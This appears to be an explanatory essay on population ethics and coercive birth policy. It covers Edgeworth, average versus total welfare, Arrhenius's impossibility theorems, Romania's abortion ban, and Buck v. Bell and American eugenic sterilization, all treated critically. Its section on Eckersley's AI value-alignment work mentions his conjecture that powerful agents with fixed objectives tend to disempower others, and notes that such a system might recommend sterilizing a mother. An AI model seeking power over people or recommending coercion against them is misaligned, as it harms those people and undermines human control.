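Suppose four classes of equal size have the welfare levels from the earlier example (10, 8, 6 and −4), and their children will have the same levels as their parents. If supporting the children takes no goods from anyone else, total welfare is highest when every class except the one at −4 has children, while average welfare is highest when only the class at 10 does. If people do compete for goods, an extra person raises the total whenever F − cy is above zero, but raises the average only when F − cy is above the existing average.

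A smaller population also leaves more goods for each person. The average view therefore favours a small, very happy population, at least until there are too few people to produce things efficiently, a complication Edgeworth acknowledged in an 1881 footnote. The total view excludes fewer people, though it can still exclude some who would have been happy, as on the island.

### Peart and Levy's criticism

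Sandra Peart and David Levy, who study the history of economics, place Edgeworth in a late nineteenth-century turn away from Adam Smith's view that a philosopher and a street porter differ mostly through habit and education. They argue in *Economists, Race, and Racism* (2020) that Edgeworth abandoned this belief in natural equality and gave eugenics a utilitarian framework.

They find it remarkable that the same book contains a model of trade between Robinson Crusoe and Friday in which both men know their own interests. If Robinson offers too low a wage, Friday can refuse and work for himself. Under the selection argument, people have no such standing, because someone else has to assess their capacity for happiness. Peart and Levy (2018), in *Theorizing About Human Capacity*, observe that individuals are usually the best judges of their own happiness, and that Edgeworth got around this by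 imagining an instrument that would let an expert measure it.

Their account of the selection argument is not quite right. They write that "lesser" people in Edgeworth's scheme have a lifetime utility of zero or below, but his cut-off is a degree of capacity, and on the island it falls among people whose lives are happy. They also write that he endorsed Galton's monasteries as a way of removing these people from the calculation of social welfare, but he mentions the monasteries as a consolation for the excluded, whose pleasures would still count. The correct reading is in one respect worse for Edgeworth, because his rule could exclude people even when nobody doubts that their lives are good.

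Hoover (2008), in *The vanity of the economist*, objects that Peart and Levy assume human equality in an earlier book without proving it. He thinks this leaves them with no argument against eugenics that doesn't beg the question. Rutherford (2005), in *Comments on Four Papers on Economics and Human Heterogeneity*, complains that they do not trace Edgeworth's idea of unequal capacity back to John Stuart Mill. They present Mill as a defender of equality, but he ranked some pleasures above others, and Edgeworth's case for unequal capacity begins from the higher pleasures.

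Edgeworth's argument is weak even if people do differ in capacity, so Hoover's objection does not rescue it. Edgeworth had no measurements of capacity and no good evidence that it followed class. The comparison with engines also leaves out that people, unlike engines, can be wronged. A woman whom the state bars from having children has a complaint of her own, however badly she converts goods into pleasure. Edgeworth counts her lost family life against his plan but never treats it as a reason to ask for her consent.

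### Never being born and being killed

In the population with levels of 10, 8, 6 and −4, the average rises from 5 to 8 if the last person is never born. Killing her has the same effect on a momentary average, which counts only people alive at a given time, but not on a lifetime average, which still counts her after her death.

In the table, the first column of figures gives the average level of the people who are alive afterwards, and the second gives the average over all the lives.

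| What happens to the fourth person | Average over the living | Average over all lives |
|---|---|---|
| She lives out her life | 5 | 5 |
| She is never born | 8 | 8 |
| She dies at birth, with a lifetime level of 0 | 8 | 6 |
| She dies now, avoiding 3 units of misery | 8 | 5.75 |
| She dies now, missing 5 units of happiness | 8 | 3.75 |

The average in the first column is the same whether the miserable person is killed or never born. In the second column, the average is only 6 even if she dies at birth, because her level rises to 0 but she is still counted. If most of her misery is in the past, killing her lowers the average, because her lifetime level falls from −4 to −9.

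Richard Henson discussed the ethics of such cases in *Utilitarianism and the Wrongness of Killing* (1971). Utilitarians usually object to killing because it causes pain, fear and grief and takes away future happiness. If a killing is painless and nobody fears or mourns it, only the lost happiness counts against it. Under a momentary average, even that loss is no objection if the victim is less happy than average, since the average rises without her. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in 1989 that average utilitarianism "cannot escape recommending the death of all those below the social mean". That is true of the momentary average but too strong for the lifetime average.

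The lifetime average still gives only partial protection. Killing someone can raise that average if their remaining years would be bad, or if they would otherwise have children with below-average lives. Averaging over years of life instead of over lives weakens the protection further. Suppose a man has had 40 years at 10 units of happiness a year and can expect another 40 at 6. If he dies now, his yearly average is 10 instead of 8, even though he loses 240 units of happiness.

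Raising either kind of average can sometimes mean more births. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a world in which a few sadistic tyrants make most people suffer so much that their lives are much worse than nothing. The victims would kill themselves if they could. The tyrants truthfully promise that any children the victims have will suffer slightly less than their parents. Having children would raise the average, so on the average view the victims ought to have them. Parfit thinks this is absurd, since the children's lives would also be much worse than nothing.

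Suppose 99 victims each have a happiness of −10 and one tyrant has a happiness of 10, for an average of −9.8. Adding 100 children at −9 raises the average to −9.4, even though it more than doubles the number of people in torment. An official who aimed to raise the average would have a reason to force the victims to have children.

### When poor people die, the poverty rate falls

Governments already use statistics that, like an average taken at one moment, can improve because someone dies. If 4 people out of 10 are poor, the poverty rate is 40 percent. If one of the poor dies, it falls to 3 out of 9, or about 33 percent, although nobody is any richer. Kanbur and Mukherjee (2003), in *Premature Mortality and Poverty Measurement*, call this a "glaring paradox" and show that it also affects measures that account for how far people fall below the poverty line. This matters in practice because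 the poor die younger than the rich all over the world.

Kanbur and Mukherjee's solution is to keep counting people after an early death. They choose a normative lifespan, such as 80 years, and include everyone who would be alive today had they lived that long. They must also give each dead person an imagined income, ideally the income she would have had by now. The choice of lifespan is partly moral. They note that without some limit, deaths from poverty in the Middle Ages would still affect today's figures.

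They give a formula for a simple case in which incomes never change and one new person replaces each person who dies. Let z be the poverty line, Yᵢ the income in position i, lᵢ the length of life of the people who hold that position, and L the normative lifespan. The number kᵢ is L divided by lᵢ, rounded up to a whole number, and N is the sum of all the kᵢ. Summing over the positions below the poverty line,

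Poverty = (1/N) × Σ kᵢ × ((z − Yᵢ)/z)ᵅ

When α is 0, this is an adjusted poverty rate, and higher values of α give more weight to the very poor. Suppose there is one poor position, whose holders die at 45, and one rich position, whose holders live to 80. The ordinary poverty rate is 50 percent. With L at 80, the poor position counts twice, once for its present holder and once for the previous one, who died early. The rich position counts once, so the adjusted rate is two thirds.

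Later economists have developed the idea. Lefèbvre, Pestieau and Ponthiere (2019), in *Premature mortality and poverty measurement in an OLG economy*, use the term "missing poor" for the people whom the usual figures leave out. *Too Young to Die* (Baland, Cassan and Decerf, 2021) combines poverty and early death in a single measure and finds that ignoring early deaths understates total deprivation worldwide in 2015 by at least 36 percent.

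The repair stops a government from improving its figures by letting poor people die, but it doesn't stop a government from improving them by preventing births. If the state prevents poor parents from having a child, that child is never counted among the living or the dead. Sterilizing the poor would therefore still lower the adjusted rate, just as the lifetime average in the table rises to 8 when the fourth person is never born.

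### Forced births in Romania

The total view can favor the opposite policy, forcing people to have children. If a child would have a welfare level of 3 and forcing the mother to bear the child would lower her welfare by 2, total welfare would rise by 1. An official who cared only about the total would have a reason to force her. A target for population size is even cruder, because it leaves out the mother's loss and the quality of the child's life.

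Romania had a policy of this kind under its communist leader Nicolae Ceaușescu, although its stated purpose was national strength, not welfare. In October 1966, Decree 770 banned abortion, which had been the country's main method of birth control. The exceptions included women over 45, women who already had four children, and pregnancies that threatened the woman's life. Modern contraceptives were very hard to get. Births nearly doubled in 1967, then fell again as women turned to illegal abortions. The state later taxed childless adults and sent doctors into workplaces to check women for pregnancy. Ceaușescu called people who avoided having children deserters. About 10,000 women died from unsafe abortions before the government that replaced him lifted the ban in December 1989.

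## Arrhenius's theorems: no ranking of populations meets every basic condition

Both the total view and the average view can give officials a reason to control births. Philosophers have been looking for a better ranking of populations since the 1980s, but the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved six theorems which suggest that they won't find one. Each theorem takes a few conditions that most people find reasonable and shows that no ranking can meet them all.

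### The Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit pointed out that, on the total view, any population, however large and happy, is worse than some much larger population whose members' lives are barely worth living. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. For example, ten billion people at a welfare level of 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while 1.1 trillion people at a level of 1 have a total of 1.1 trillion. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2021) describes what such a life might be like. It could contain just enough ecstasy to outweigh its agony, offer nothing better than potatoes and Muzak, or end at 40 instead of 80.

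The average view and a critical-level view both avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they imply that it can be better to add people whose lives are not worth living than to add people whose lives are worth living. Arrhenius (2000) called this the Sadistic Conclusion in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*.

Suppose 100 people have a welfare level of 10, and the choice is between adding one person at −10 and adding 100 people at 1. Average welfare is 9.8 with the miserable person and 5.5 with the 100 mildly happy people. With a critical level of 5, the critical-level sum is 485 with the miserable person and 100 with the mildly happy people. So on both views it is better to add the miserable person, because each mildly happy person counts as a small loss and the 100 small losses together exceed the one large loss.

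Critical-level views cannot avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, because avoiding the first requires a critical level above zero and avoiding the second requires a level of exactly zero. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (Bossert, Cato and Kamaga, 2022) extends this result to a much wider class of rankings, including compromises that multiply average welfare by a factor that grows with the population and then levels off. These compromises resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones, and they also imply the Sadistic Conclusion if they avoid the Repugnant one. The proof further assumes, roughly, that inequality within a group matters less and less as the population around it grows.

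### A proof with four populations

Arrhenius's second theorem has the shortest proof that still uses fairly modest conditions. It is a tighter version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, which relied on the claim that adding people with good lives never makes a population worse. The theorem has four conditions, each of which assumes that the populations do not differ in any other important way:

- **Quality.** There is at least one population, whose members all have the same very high welfare, that is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare.
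- **Inequality Aversion.** Take any number of people at a high level and choose any two lower levels. If enough people live at the lowest level alongside them, it would be at least as good for everyone to be at the middle level.
- **Egalitarian Dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare and is better off than everyone in the other, then that equal population is better.
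- **Dominance Addition.** Adding people whose lives are worth living, while also making everyone else better off, does not make a population worse.

The Quality condition rules out the Repugnant Conclusion. The proof also assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive. In other words, if X ranks at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then X must rank at least as high as Z.

Let A be a population of the kind that Quality promises, with n people at 100. Now imagine raising those n people to 110 and adding m others at 1. Inequality Aversion guarantees that if m is large enough, it would be at least as good for all of them to be at 2. Choose such an m, and compare four populations:

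- A: n people at 100
- B: the same n people at 110, plus m people at 1
- C: n + m people at 2
- D: n + m people at 3

The conditions then give four verdicts:

1. B is no worse than A, by Dominance Addition.
2. C is at least as good as B, by Inequality Aversion.
3. D is better than C, by Egalitarian Dominance.
4. A is at least as good as D, by Quality.

Since D is better than C, and C is at least as good as B, D is better than B. Since A is at least as good as D, A is also better than B, which contradicts the result from Dominance Addition. Therefore, no ranking can meet all four conditions.

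Thomas gives a compact version of this proof in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*. He notes that some contradiction remains even if Dominance Addition requires only that B not be worse than A, rather than at least as good. This matters because some philosophers think certain populations cannot be compared.

A numerical example shows where the familiar formulas fail. Suppose n is 100, m is 10,800, the critical level is 5, and suffering is measured by how far the welfare of whole lives falls below zero.

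| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level sum | Suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 people at 100 | 10,000 | 100 | 9,500 | 0 |
| B: 100 at 110 and 10,800 at 1 | 21,800 | 2 | −32,700 | 0 |
| C: 10,900 at 2 | 21,800 | 2 | −32,700 | 0 |
| D: 10,900 at 3 | 32,700 | 3 | −21,800 | 0 |

The total view breaks Quality because it ranks D above A. The average and critical-level views break Dominance Addition because they rank B far below A, even though everyone in A gains and everyone added has a life worth living. If suffering is measured this way, negative utilitarianism breaks Egalitarian Dominance because it ranks C and D as equally good, since nobody in either has a life below zero.

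Inequality Aversion is the condition most open to doubt, since it allows people with wonderful lives to lose nearly everything. Arrhenius defends it by deriving it from a milder principle, Non-Elitism, under which a slight loss to one person can be made up for by raising enough worse-off people to that person's new level. Repeated exchanges of this kind add up to the enormous losses that Inequality Aversion allows.

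The number of people also becomes enormous. Suppose each person who drops one unit must be matched with one person lifted from level 1. One person at level 110 then becomes two people at 109, four at 108 and so on, until there are 2¹⁰⁸ people at level 2, which is more than 10³². The derivation shows only that some finite number is enough, not that this many are necessary.

### The sixth theorem

Some philosophers, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, think we should accept the Repugnant Conclusion. They can drop Quality, so the second theorem is no great problem for them. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore set out a theorem that does not depend on avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion.

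Arrhenius starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. This is the claim that for any population with very high welfare, and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and a great many barely good ones. The total view implies this too. A population of 100 people at welfare 100 has a total of 10,000. If 1,000 people are in torment at −100, adding 110,001 people at 1 brings the combined total to 10,001. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion might still reject this one because suffering seems to matter more than happiness.

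Arrhenius's sixth theorem shows that no ranking meets all of these conditions:

- **Egalitarian Dominance**, as in the second theorem.
- **General Non-Extreme Priority.** A slight loss to one person, however badly off, can be made up for by raising enough other people from barely good lives to excellent ones.
- **Non-Elitism**, the principle about slight losses to better-off people.
- **Weak Non-Sadism.** There is some number of terrible lives such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding those terrible lives.
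- **Weak Quality Addition.** There is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

The wording of Weak Quality Addition includes a correction by Thomas, who found a mistake in Arrhenius's proof. The correction fixes the number of terrible lives in advance, so that the number cannot vary with who else exists. This makes the condition slightly stronger, but it still seems very plausible.

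The theorem means that supporters of the total view must defend more than the claim that a vast, barely happy population might be better than a small, blissful one. They must also accept that enough barely good lives can make up for torment. The average and critical-level views break Weak Non-Sadism, because adding enough mildly happy people can lower their scores by more than adding any fixed number of people in torment. Negative utilitarianism breaks General Non-Extreme Priority, because it holds that no amount of extra happiness can make up for even slightly more suffering.

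### The ways out, and the births they favour

People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion usually adopt the total view. It favours large families even if living standards fall, and it counts against a birth only when the child would be miserable or would lower other people's welfare too much. An official who followed it would also accept the births of some people in torment if enough barely happy people were born too.

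On a critical-level view or the average view, a birth makes a population better only if the child's welfare is above a threshold. Both views therefore count against the birth of children like the one at 3 in the earlier example, who would be glad to be alive. A higher threshold gives an official a reason to prevent more such births.

Supporters of a critical level can still resist the theorem by rejecting Dominance Addition. If adding mildly happy people can make the world worse, there is no obvious reason why a gain of 10 units for each of the original people must always make up for it. But they then have to accept that B in the table is worse than A, even though nobody in B has any complaint.

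### Haydn, the oyster and tiny risks

A ranking can also give some kinds of welfare absolute priority over others. Thornley illustrates this in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* with a story by the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can have the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster, which feels only mild pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Many people would choose Haydn however long the oyster lived. Each extra day makes the oyster's life a little better, yet no number of days seems to make it as good as Haydn's.

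A view called Lexical Totalism explains this by giving every life two numbers, (h, l). The first measures higher goods, such as autonomy, love and meaning, and the second measures lower goods, such as mild pleasure. The life with the higher h is better, and l matters only when the h values are equal. The view compares populations the same way, using the sum of h and the sum of l across all lives in each population.

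This blocks the four-population proof if people at 100 and 110 have higher goods and people at 1, 2 and 3 have none. No number of people at 2 can then make C as good as B, so Inequality Aversion is false. Lexical Totalism also meets all five conditions of the sixth theorem, as long as "slight" changes in welfare never involve higher goods. In his proof, Arrhenius assumes that a finite series of slight changes can connect any two welfare levels. If no such series connects an excellent life to a barely good one, slight losses never add up to the loss of everything important.

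This ranking's implications for births depend on who is likely to have higher goods. Adding a child with only lower goods improves the outcome if no one else loses anything. But if supporting such children would reduce anyone else's autonomy or meaning even slightly, no number of their births would make up for the loss. The ranking would suit an official who believed that disabled children could not lead meaningful lives, much as it suited Edgeworth that the higher pleasures were the most pleasant. Forced sterilization also destroys autonomy, which the view counts as a higher good, but the view would still permit the operation if it protected more autonomy elsewhere.

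Thornley argues that this way out fails once we take risk into account. Every policy has some chance of producing different results, so nobody ever chooses between populations with certainty. He therefore replaces guaranteed losses with tiny increases in the risk of loss. Suppose one person's chance of losing her autonomy rises by 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, and in return a very large number of other people get more pleasure. If a coin with that chance of landing heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be less than 1 in 10⁷³.

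Enough pleasure for enough people clearly seems able to justify such a risk. But after 10¹⁰⁰ repetitions the person is certain to lose her autonomy, and if each step was no worse than the one before, the whole exchange is acceptable by transitivity. This restores Non-Elitism, even when there are gaps between welfare levels. Thornley treats General Non-Extreme Priority in the same way, and the sixth theorem holds again.

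A defender of absolute priority has to say that no amount of pleasure for anyone could justify even the first of these increases. That is very hard to believe, since people accept some risk of serious harm for pleasure whenever they drive to a party. Some philosophers would give up transitivity instead, but then the official could prefer B to A, C to B, D to C and A to D, which leaves her with no stable answer.

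### Populations that cannot be compared

Arrhenius's theorems already allow for incomplete rankings, in which some pairs of populations are incomparable. Two populations are incomparable when neither is better and they are not equally good either. Someone who accepts incomparability therefore still has to weaken one of the conditions.

In the four-population example, suppose A cannot be compared with any of the others. Then B is not worse than A, so Dominance Addition holds. Quality fails because A is no longer at least as good as D, but the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow, since D is not better than A. We could no longer claim that the small, happy population is better, but we would not have to claim that it is worse.

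This creates a range of births that the ranking gives no reason to encourage or prevent. If a child would have a mildly good life, her existence might be incomparable with her never existing, so the state could not raise a welfare score by interfering. This is the approach's most attractive feature for anyone worried about coercion, but the protection is weak. An official who thinks he may bring about any outcome that is not worse than the alternatives could still impose whichever one he liked.

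### From better outcomes to right actions

None of the six theorems refers to force. A population might be smaller because women with schooling and jobs chose to have fewer children, or because the state sterilized them. Sterilization would lower the women's welfare, but gains to other people could make the overall distribution of welfare the same in both cases. The theorems' conditions apply only when other things are equal, and someone who thinks force matters in itself will say that they are not equal here.

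A ranking does not by itself settle what anyone should do, so a theory of what people ought to do might avoid the paradoxes. In *The paradoxes of future generations and normative theory*, Arrhenius (2004) asks whether they carry over to such theories or, as some believe, disappear. To see how they might carry over, suppose B is better than A, C is better than B, D is better than C, and A is better than D. If it is wrong to choose an outcome when a better one is available, then someone who can bring about any of the four does wrong whatever she chooses.

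Arrhenius discusses the possible reply that such choices are neither right nor wrong because moral theory does not cover cases with cyclical evaluations. He compares this with the limits quantum mechanics places on predicting where an electron will go next. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a government choosing a population policy must still act.

Later work gives some reason to think that the paradoxes do return. Stewart, in *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics*, drops the assumption that there is a "better than" relation at all. He considers only which options a person may choose from each menu, which can serve as a theory of right action. The Mere Addition Paradox comes back if choices satisfy a condition called Path Independence. In the notation of *Acyclic population ethics and menu dependent relations*, where C(S) is the set of acceptable options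 from menu S,

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T))

In other words, one can split a large menu in two, shortlist the acceptable options from each part, and choose from the combined shortlist without changing the result.

Cato, Harada and Oshitani offer two further impossibility results that bear on the position of deontologists, who deny that we must always produce the most welfare and so might be expected to find the Repugnant Conclusion less troubling.

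These results make it doubtful that appealing to duties instead of outcomes solves the problem of which population to choose. But choosing an outcome is still different from forcing it on people. A rule against compulsory pregnancy, for example, rules out some options before anyone applies a ranking, and it can do so even if the remaining options can't be sensibly ranked.

### When rival rankings agree

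Arrhenius and colleagues doubt that governments need to settle these puzzles before acting on climate change, because rankings that conflict in theory can still support the same policy. Their main example is investment in the education and well-being of young women in developing countries. The women and the people around them would live better lives, which would raise average well-being. Some of the women would choose to have fewer children, which counts as a loss on the total view. But if slower climate change allows enough additional good lives in later centuries, total well-being would rise too. The total view, the average view and views that focus on the worst off would then all support the policy.

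The example assumes that we know these effects, which Arrhenius and colleagues admit social science cannot establish. They also accept that there may be no available climate policy that every ranking favours. Non-human animals are a likely exception, because policies may change their numbers much more than their average welfare.

Their other suggestion is to apply the conditions only to populations of a realistic size. The theorems allow populations of any size, but no government will ever choose between populations larger than, say, 10⁸⁰, an estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. A ranking can follow the total view up to that limit and let the value of extra people level off beyond it. Arrhenius and colleagues prove that such a ranking avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion and meets limited versions of the other conditions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem.

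They concede that this may not remove what people found repugnant. If the limit is 10⁵⁸ people and an excellent life is 100 times as good as a barely good one, the ranking would still put some population with barely good lives above a population of almost 10⁵⁶ people with excellent lives. Philosophers might also prove new theorems for limited populations by restating the conditions to fit such populations.

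Agreement between rankings is useful when the policy is schooling, but it can also support preventing births. Arrhenius and colleagues give a deliberately fanciful case in which we are sure that certain future lives would contain only terrible suffering and that preventing them would also reduce emissions. If nothing else matters, every plausible ranking recommends not creating those lives. An official who wrongly believed this about the children of the poor could therefore cite every plausible ranking in support of preventing their births. Her mistake would be factual, so a better theory of population would not correct it.

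### Learning values from people

The computer scientist Peter Eckersley applied the theorems to automated decisions. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019), he argues that a system making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective that ranks every possible outcome. His examples include autonomous weapons, risk assessments in criminal courts, and software that allocates doctors' time and may have to weigh some people's fertility against other people's length of life. He thinks bureaucracies that follow rigid rules have the same problem.

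Eckersley argues that programmers can't avoid choosing between the conditions by having a system learn its objective from people, if the result is still a complete ranking. One such method is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what a person wants from that person's behaviour and guidance. If supervisors compare A with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A, and they find all four conditions convincing, their answers will form a circle. A complete ranking must contradict at least one of those answers, however many more are collected. Eckersley adds that methods of this kind may favour people who already exist, since only they can supply the preferences.

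People might change their answers once they noticed the circle. They would then have to decide which condition to give up. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of these choices into a system while people disagree so much about them.

Eckersley proposes a partial ranking, in which the system can report that it cannot order two outcomes. He proves that in any circle of comparisons, at least two must stay open, because the others would settle a single open one. For example, if the system ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and D above C, then it must also rank D above A and cannot leave that comparison open.

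Alternatively, the system could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. But every complete ranking must break at least one of the four conditions, so the chances of breaking each of them add up to at least 1, and at least one of those chances must be 1/4 or more. In general, for a circle of n steps, no assignment of probabilities can bring every chance below 1/n.

Neither method settles what the system should do when it is unsure. It could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option. Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing, for instance, can harm patients who are waiting for treatment.

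He also conjectures that powerful agents with completely certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He proves neither claim. In any case, uncertainty about population ethics would protect only people about whom the rankings disagree. A system that is unsure whether to follow the total view, the average view, a critical-level view or negative utilitarianism may be unsure whether a child with an expected welfare level of 3 should be born. It would usually have no such doubt about a child with an expected level of −4, and a partial ranking would not rule out recommending that the child's mother be sterilized.

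## Buck v. Bell: the welfare case for sterilization in the United States

In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilize a young woman named Carrie Buck, because state officials expected her to have mentally deficient children. The officials said the operation would be good for her as well as for society. More than thirty states passed sterilization laws, and doctors performed more than 60,000 operations under them, according to the Buck v. Bell Centennial Archive (2026).

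### From Galton to Virginia's 1924 law

In a 1904 lecture, Galton defined eugenics as the science of all the influences that improve the inborn qualities of a race. This definition doesn't mention how well people's lives go. Galton mainly favoured positive eugenics, while the American movement concentrated on negative eugenics, as Carlson explains in *Scientific Origins of Eugenics*.

Harry Clay Sharp, a prison doctor in Indiana, began performing vasectomies on prisoners in 1899 because he feared that masturbation caused hereditary decline. He and his colleagues campaigned for a law, and in 1907 Indiana passed the country's first eugenic sterilization statute. According to *Progress in Sterilization Legislation* (1913), two surgeons and the institution's doctor examined inmates put forward by the staff, and could operate if they thought it inadvisable for an inmate to have children and saw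 no prospect of improvement. They did not have to consider whether the operation would benefit the inmate.

By early 1921 fifteen states had passed sterilization laws, but state courts had struck down five of them. Wellerstein (2011), in *States of Eugenics*, explains that many doctors were afraid to operate under a law that might be invalid. Harry Laughlin, who helped run the Eugenics Record Office in New York, published a model statute in 1922 to solve this problem. He wanted the law to require officials to act, and complained that a single "may" in the chain of instructions made the whole procedure optional. His statute covered the "socially inadequate", who included the blind, the deaf, orphans and paupers. Laughlin defined these people by their failure to remain useful members of society, which measures their usefulness to others rather than their own welfare. Germany's sterilization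 law of 1933 also drew on his model.

*Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) traces Virginia's law to a lawsuit and a budget crisis. Albert Priddy, who ran the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, began sterilizing patients in 1916 under a law that let him give any "moral, medical and surgical treatment" he thought proper. One of them was Willie Mallory, whom Richmond police had arrested while her husband was away working at a sawmill. She testified that a doctor tested her mind by asking whether she could tell if there was salt in bread and whether she knew how to tie her shoes. When he found no grounds for committing her, a probation officer suggested writing that she was "unable to control her nerves".

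Priddy sterilized Mallory and one of her daughters, and Mallory sued him for $5,000. He won by claiming the operation was medically necessary, but the judge reportedly warned him to stop until the law changed.

Virginia was short of money in 1923, and the governor pressed the state hospitals to cut spending. Their board proposed sterilizing patients so that they could leave the crowded institutions and "become producers and not propagate their kind". Aubrey Strode, a former state senator and a friend of Priddy's, drafted the bill, which passed in 1924 with two votes against. Although the proposal had begun as a way to save money, the law's opening lines declared that sterilization could promote "the health of the patient and the welfare of society".

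### The Supreme Court's reasoning

Priddy wanted a test case before he operated on anyone under the new law. He chose Carrie Buck, an 18-year-old inmate whose mother was also at the Colony. The case took the name of his successor, John Bell. The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one, and the dissenter, Pierce Butler, gave no reasons. Holmes (1927) set out the majority's argument in *Buck v. Bell* in a few paragraphs.

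Justice Holmes relied on the Virginia courts' finding that sterilization would promote Carrie Buck's own welfare, supposedly by allowing her release. Under the 1924 act, officials regarded women like her as a menace if they could have children, but as safe to release if they could not. Suppose the rest of her life would be worth 2 in the Colony, 6 outside it after sterilization, and 9 outside it with the chance of a family. The operation raises her welfare from 2 to 6 only because the state has ruled out 9, just as paying a ransom benefits a hostage only because the kidnapper has ruled out release without it.

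Holmes wrote that sterilization would also benefit society by preventing "our being swamped with incompetence". He thought this was better than waiting to execute "degenerate offspring for crime" or letting them starve. He also argued that a country which may ask its best citizens to die for the public welfare may ask for smaller sacrifices from people who "sap the strength of the State". This reasoning would justify far too much, since almost any sacrifice is smaller than death. For example, it would allow the state to take a kidney from every inmate.

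Holmes then compared sterilization with vaccination. In 1905 the Court had upheld a five-dollar fine on a man who refused a smallpox vaccine during an outbreak, and Holmes thought the principle was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". But a vaccine usually protects the person who receives it, and it doesn't permanently take away an ability most people value. Sherlock (1978), in *From Stigma to Sterilization*, points out that the comparison also treats mental disability as a disease that spreads through a community unless it is stopped.

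Carrie Buck's lawyer had apparently argued that no circumstances could justify such an order. Holmes replied that the Court could not say the state's grounds did not exist, and that "if they exist, they justify the result". That sentence is his whole argument for the premise that no rule limits the means. He looked closely at the procedure and praised its notices, hearings and appeals. But a fair hearing on whether a woman meets the test for sterilization does not help her if the test itself is unjust. He ended with the line "Three generations of imbeciles are enough", meaning Carrie Buck, her mother and her baby daughter.

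As Sherlock notes, Holmes never mentioned any right that might count against the benefits. Michigan's supreme court had called having children a natural and constitutional right in 1925, but it upheld sterilization because no citizen had rights "superior to the common welfare". On that reasoning, the right gives way whenever violating it would improve the common welfare, so it is not a side constraint.

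### Welfare and human worth

Supporters of sterilization mixed claims about how well people's lives would go with claims about how much those people were worth. The Human Betterment Foundation's *Human Sterilization*, a pamphlet from a Californian campaign group, contains both. The table separates the two kinds of claim and gives the assumption each claim depends on.

| Claim | Who would supposedly gain | What it assumes |
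|---|---|---|
| Children would be spared bad lives | The children | Their lives would fall below zero |
| Patients could leave institutions and live without the burden of children | The patients | No less drastic help would serve them as well |
| Families and taxpayers would save money | Other people | The savings outweigh the patients' losses |
| There would be fewer "degenerate" people | Nobody in particular | Some people are worth less than others |

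The foundation wrote that many mentally ill people should not have children "for the welfare of those children". But it gave no reason to think that the children's lives would be worse than nothing. It predicted inherited handicaps and poor care, and a child with both might still have a life worth living. (Whether anyone can benefit from never being born is a separate problem.)

Virginia's highest court, which ruled on the case before Holmes did, spoke of "raising the average standard of intelligence" in the state. A state can raise average intelligence, like average happiness, by preventing the births of people who would fall below the average, without making anyone more intelligent.

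The claims about worth made it easier to leave the patients' losses out of the calculation, because an official who thinks of a woman as defective stock is unlikely to ask how much she wants a child. The Human Betterment Foundation promised to protect patients, but in the same pamphlet it said that people use contraception for their own benefit, whereas states order sterilization "for the benefit of the State".

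### Gosney and Popenoe's study of California

*Sterilization for human betterment* (Gosney and Popenoe, 1929) provided the main evidence for the welfare argument, a survey of about 6,000 operations in California. E. S. Gosney, a rich lemon grower, commissioned and paid for the research, and Paul Popenoe had worked as a date grower. According to an excerpt on the history website Bunk, Popenoe concluded from what he saw that about ten million Americans, roughly a tenth of the population, should be sterilized. Gosney and Popenoe founded the Human Betterment Foundation in 1928 to promote the cause.

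The foundation's pamphlet summarizing the study reports that three quarters of the "feebleminded" girls had been "sex delinquents" before sterilization, but only one in twelve was a sex offender after sterilization and release on parole. The comparison is badly flawed. Officials often committed girls to institutions because of their sexual behaviour, so the earlier figure was bound to be high, while the later figure covers women whom the staff thought fit for release and then supervised. The foundation concluded only that sterilization combined with parole does not increase delinquency, but even that is unproven without a comparison to similar women released without the operation.

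The pamphlet also claims that families nearly always consented. Yet Popenoe himself reported that as many as a quarter of the women at Sonoma State Hospital were sterilized as a condition of release, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Human Betterment Foundation (1928-1942)*. A family that signed to get a daughter home may not have wanted the operation, and its signature does not show that she wanted it. The foundation assured readers that patients could appeal to the courts, but Wellerstein found that California's law had no appeal procedure until 1951.

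The estimates of savings were no better. The foundation counted 18 million Americans who would at some time suffer from mental illness or disability, and estimated that caring for them cost a billion dollars a year or more. *Sterilization Legislation in the United States Today*, published in the Birth Control Review in 1933, made a similar appeal but put the number at about ten million. Most of the billion dollars would go to people who already existed, and sterilizing them would not reduce the cost of treating their illnesses.

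Poor people were also more likely to undergo the operation. *Eugenic Sterilization in California* compared 838 private patients of a psychiatrist with patients sterilized in the state's hospitals and found that the private patients came from much better-off homes. According to its abstract, this difference does not show that mental illness is more common among the better-off.

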